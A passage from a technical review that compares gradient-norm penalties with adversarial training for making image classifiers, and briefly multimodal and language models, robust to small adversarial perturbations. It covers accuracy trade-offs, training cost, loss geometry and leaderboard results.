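Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about five points more robust than their best models. That was the lead of the network trained at 2/255 when tested at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 led by 12.7 points in the same test, but it lost much more clean accuracy.

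In this table, the penalty is best compared with the network adversarially trained at 2/255. That network beat the stronger penalty on clean images and at both attack sizes, so the penalty's only advantage was that it trained in half the time. Matching the training budget to the attack size also mattered. At 2/255, the network trained for that budget was six points more robust than the one trained for 8/255, so the small ImageNet gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 should be interpreted with caution.

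The penalty's deficit at 8/255 shrank from 12.7 points in the first study to 2.5 in the second. The network, the training recipe and the attacks all changed between the two, so the smaller deficit can't be attributed to any one change.

### The price in clean accuracy

The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points compared with the ordinary Swin-B, and adversarial training lowered it by 7.0, so the penalty comes out 0.6 points ahead when compared only with adversarial training. Someone deciding whether to defend a model at all needs the comparison with the ordinary network, which robustness papers often leave out.

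*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture, so the penalised Swin-B lost slightly less than is typical. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average drop was 7.6 points, although many of those comparisons use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one.

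The penalised PreActResNet-18 lost more than that, 11.6 points against its own undefended baseline. This understates the loss, because the baseline trained for only 50 epochs. Bunzel's reference accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 93.0%. Compared with that, accuracy was about 15 points lower with the penalty and about 23 points lower with adversarial training.

Strengthening the penalty raises robust accuracy, but each further gain requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 11.7 points. The Swin-B was already near the point where a stronger penalty stops helping, since the heavier penalty described earlier lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points.

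That setting was the most robust that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried, with 52.5% robust accuracy. Adversarial training did better on both measures, reaching 77.2% clean and 56.1% robust accuracy. A stronger penalty therefore cannot close the gap on this network, and getting more than about 52% robust accuracy requires a different method.

### Computing time and one-step training

Ordinary training takes two passes through the network per batch, one forward and one backward. Each PGD step adds two more, so three-step adversarial training takes eight. The penalty with double backpropagation takes five. Measured training times closely match these counts. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues put a 100-epoch run at roughly a week on eight V100 GPUs, so the penalty saves a few days.

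The penalty saves more passes over adversarial training when the attack is longer, since training with a seven-step attack takes 16 passes. Finite differences reduce training with the penalty to four passes. On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman's ResNet-50s took 33 to 34 hours to train with the penalty, compared with 20 hours for an undefended one.

The penalty takes less time than adversarial training but doesn't save memory. Double backpropagation has to keep the computation graph of the first backward pass, while PGD can discard each step's graph before starting the next. On a small GPU, the penalty may therefore require smaller batches, which would lose part of the time saved.

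One-step adversarial training takes even less computation, with four passes. Its weakness is catastrophic overfitting, a sudden form of the overfitting to FGSM described earlier. Accuracy under FGSM remains good while accuracy under PGD collapses.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B this way for 100 epochs, adding random noise before each step as the usual precaution. The network collapsed at epoch 43, but just before that it was only 0.8 points less robust under ten-step PGD than the penalised network, which never collapsed. Stopping early would therefore have given nearly the same robustness with less computation, but knowing when to stop requires running PGD tests throughout training.

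Earlier one-step methods also perform worse even without an evident collapse. The toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) lists an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with FGSM as 8.7 points less robust under AutoAttack and 9.5 points less accurate on clean images than one trained with the toolkit's own adversarial recipe. "Free" adversarial training, which reuses gradients to save time, was 6.3 points less robust and 5.1 points less accurate than the toolkit's recipe.

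One-step attacks are better used early in training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) pre-train on small images with one-step attacks, then fine-tune briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. For a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, pre-training with one-step and three-step attacks gave the same accuracy after fine-tuning, 52.5% under 20-step PGD, but the one-step version took half the computation. Using one-step attacks in fine-tuning as well gave 50.6%, so this network did not collapse.

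Shrinking the pre-training images from 224 to 112 pixels per side cut computation by a further three quarters, but lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points and clean accuracy by 2.5. The penalty's 37% saving on the Swin-B came with a 4.5-point loss of robust accuracy, so computing time alone is no longer a strong reason to prefer it. However, the two comparisons use different networks and attacks, and small images might speed up penalised training too.

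### Away from the clean image

The penalised Swin-B is less robust than the adversarially trained one, even though their gradients at clean images are equally small. Over 3,200 ImageNet validation images, the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both networks and 28.7 for the ordinary one. The gradients of the penalised and adversarially trained networks differ at points a short distance from the clean images.

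Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took 1,000 images, attacked each with five-step PGD at 4/255, and measured the loss and its gradient along the straight line from the clean image to the attacked one. The adversarially trained network had the higher loss very close to the clean image, but the penalised network's loss overtook it further along the line. The gradients grew substantially in both networks, but faster in the penalised one. The penalised network's normalised curvature, the largest curvature divided by the size of the gradient, also rose steeply a very short distance from the clean image.

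An invented example shows why this matters more for larger attacks. Suppose that both networks start with a slope of 1, and that the slope grows by 0.5 per unit of distance in the penalised network and by 0.25 in the other. The loss rises by the average slope times the distance:

| Distance | Rise, slope growing by 0.5 | Rise, slope growing by 0.25 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 11% |
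| 4 | 8 | 6 | 33% |

The measured gaps follow the same pattern, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255.

A test with random points instead of attacks gave a similar result. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues drew two random points within 4/255 of an image, picked a third point on the line between them, and compared its loss with a linear interpolation of the losses at the first two. The mean squared error of the interpolation was about 190 times smaller for the penalised network than for the ordinary one, and about 430 times smaller for the adversarially trained network. The errors varied very widely between images.

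One proposed explanation is that the penalised network overfits to the clean images, because the penalty measures the loss gradient only there. The two networks also had different gradients on clean images that they misclassified: the adversarially trained network's were almost always large, while the penalised network's were often small. The penalty may therefore be partly flattening the loss around mistakes, which cannot raise robust accuracy.

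### Penalising gradients at attacked images

The adversarially trained Swin-B was fine-tuned for one epoch with the penalty computed on images attacked with three-step PGD, the remedy mentioned earlier. Its robust accuracy rose only from 56.12% to 56.49%, and its clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%.

A gain of 0.4 points for a loss of 0.6 is not much of an improvement, though a single epoch is too short to show what the combination could do if used from the start of training. The combination also loses the penalty's main advantage, which is that it needs less computation. Three attack steps add six passes to the penalty's five, for a total of 11 per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training alone. Using the extra computation for more attack steps or longer training might help more, but this experiment did not test that.

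### How far adversarial training has moved on

The highest published accuracies come from networks much larger than those in the matched comparisons. According to Bunzel's survey of July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so that year's records still stand. The best entry on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 75.3% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy, and the best on ImageNet at 4/255 has 62.1% robust and 78.8% clean accuracy. Both use MeanSparse, which modifies the features of a trained network to make it more robust.

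Data and model size produced most of the progress on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted formulas that predict the best network size and number of training images for a given amount of computation. A very wide network trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, then reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. A second network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, beating the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters.

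On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues far exceeded the best result on the leaderboard. They trained a one-billion-parameter vision transformer on about a billion captioned web images, and it reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Although they trained it only against ℓ∞ attacks, it also beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and about 13 points under ℓ1 attacks.

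The penalised Swin-B's 51.6% is 10.5 points behind the best leaderboard entry on ImageNet and 19.4 points behind Wang and colleagues' network. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network is almost 36 points behind the record. Little of that gap is due to the penalty, because the adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 in the same experiment is also 33 points behind.

These records do undermine the argument for the penalty based on clean accuracy. With enough data, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 achieved higher clean accuracy and far greater robustness than either penalised network in the 2019 table. It is unclear whether the penalty would benefit as much from scale. Moving from Swin-B to Swin-L added 2.4 points to the penalised network's robust accuracy and 3.7 points to MIMIR's, which is mildly discouraging.

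### Beyond image classifiers

Gradient penalties have long been used outside classification. Finlay and Oberman mention their use in stabilising generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, and in autoencoders that learn features insensitive to small changes. For text and tabular data, most of the evidence comes from experiments with the annotation penalty and related methods, such as those by Ross and colleagues on newsgroup posts and by Erion and colleagues on gene data. These experiments tested which inputs a model relied on but did not test whether it could withstand an attack.

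Adversarial training is the defence studied in models that combine images and language. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies it twice to LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. It first trains the image encoder on attacked images, then attacks the images again while teaching the whole model to follow instructions. The second stage added robustness only when the encoder was already robust, and training failed completely with an ordinary encoder.

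*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders for such models, including several from Wang and colleagues' project. In one comparison, the best adversarially trained encoder scored 57.8 under attacks of 4/255 and 72.4 without an attack. The ordinary encoder scored 28.4 under the same attacks and 75.5 without them. Newer systems can therefore benefit from progress in large-scale adversarial training, and users only have to replace the encoder.

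The penalty is also less suited to text, because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a gradient exists only with respect to those numbers. Penalizing this gradient would limit the effect of small changes to the embeddings, but an attacker who rewrites a sentence changes them by large amounts, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of large changes.

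In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured how robust Pythia 160M, a small language model, was to small embedding changes as it trained on ordinary text. Its robustness rose at about the same time as a few internal activations became extremely large. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, setting the four largest activations to zero cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations lowered it only to 57%.

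None of these models had a defence, and removing the large activations also more than halved the GPT's ordinary accuracy, so the result can't replace a test of the penalty. Such a test would need to include an undefended model trained for just as long, because some robustness appears without any penalty. The gradient-norm penalty is still essentially untested on large language models.

### Which method for which need

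It is worth checking whether a published robust network will do before training a new one. RobustBench distributes ImageNet models trained with each method, and fine-tuning one takes far less computation than a full training run.

Neither method makes a network classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two candidate classes. They also tested 17 other robust models, including both penalised Swin Transformers. On average, these models agreed with a participant 67% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time.

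For other needs, the evidence supports these starting points:

| Need | Starting point | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Highest robust accuracy at benchmark budgets | Multi-step adversarial training | It leads by about 4.5 to 7 points on ImageNet with networks of equal size |
| Resistance to very small changes, with limited computing time | Gradient-norm penalty | The gap is about one point at 2/255, but the network needs smooth activations |
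| A network that must keep its ReLU activations | Adversarial training | The exact penalty failed on a ReLU ResNet-50 at the strength it needed |
| Clean accuracy within about two points of an undefended network | Adversarial training with a small budget | On CIFAR-10 in 2019, it was eight points more robust at 2/255 than a weak penalty with similar clean accuracy |
| Less noisy, more stable gradient maps | Either method | The penalty trains faster, but faithfulness needs a separate test |
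| Removing a shortcut with a known position | Annotation penalty plus PGD on the marked pixels | The test is accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer works |
| A guarantee for individual predictions | Randomised smoothing | It covers ℓ2 changes and needs many noisy copies of each image |
| A multimodal model that faces altered images | An adversarially trained image encoder | Gradient penalties have no comparable record there |
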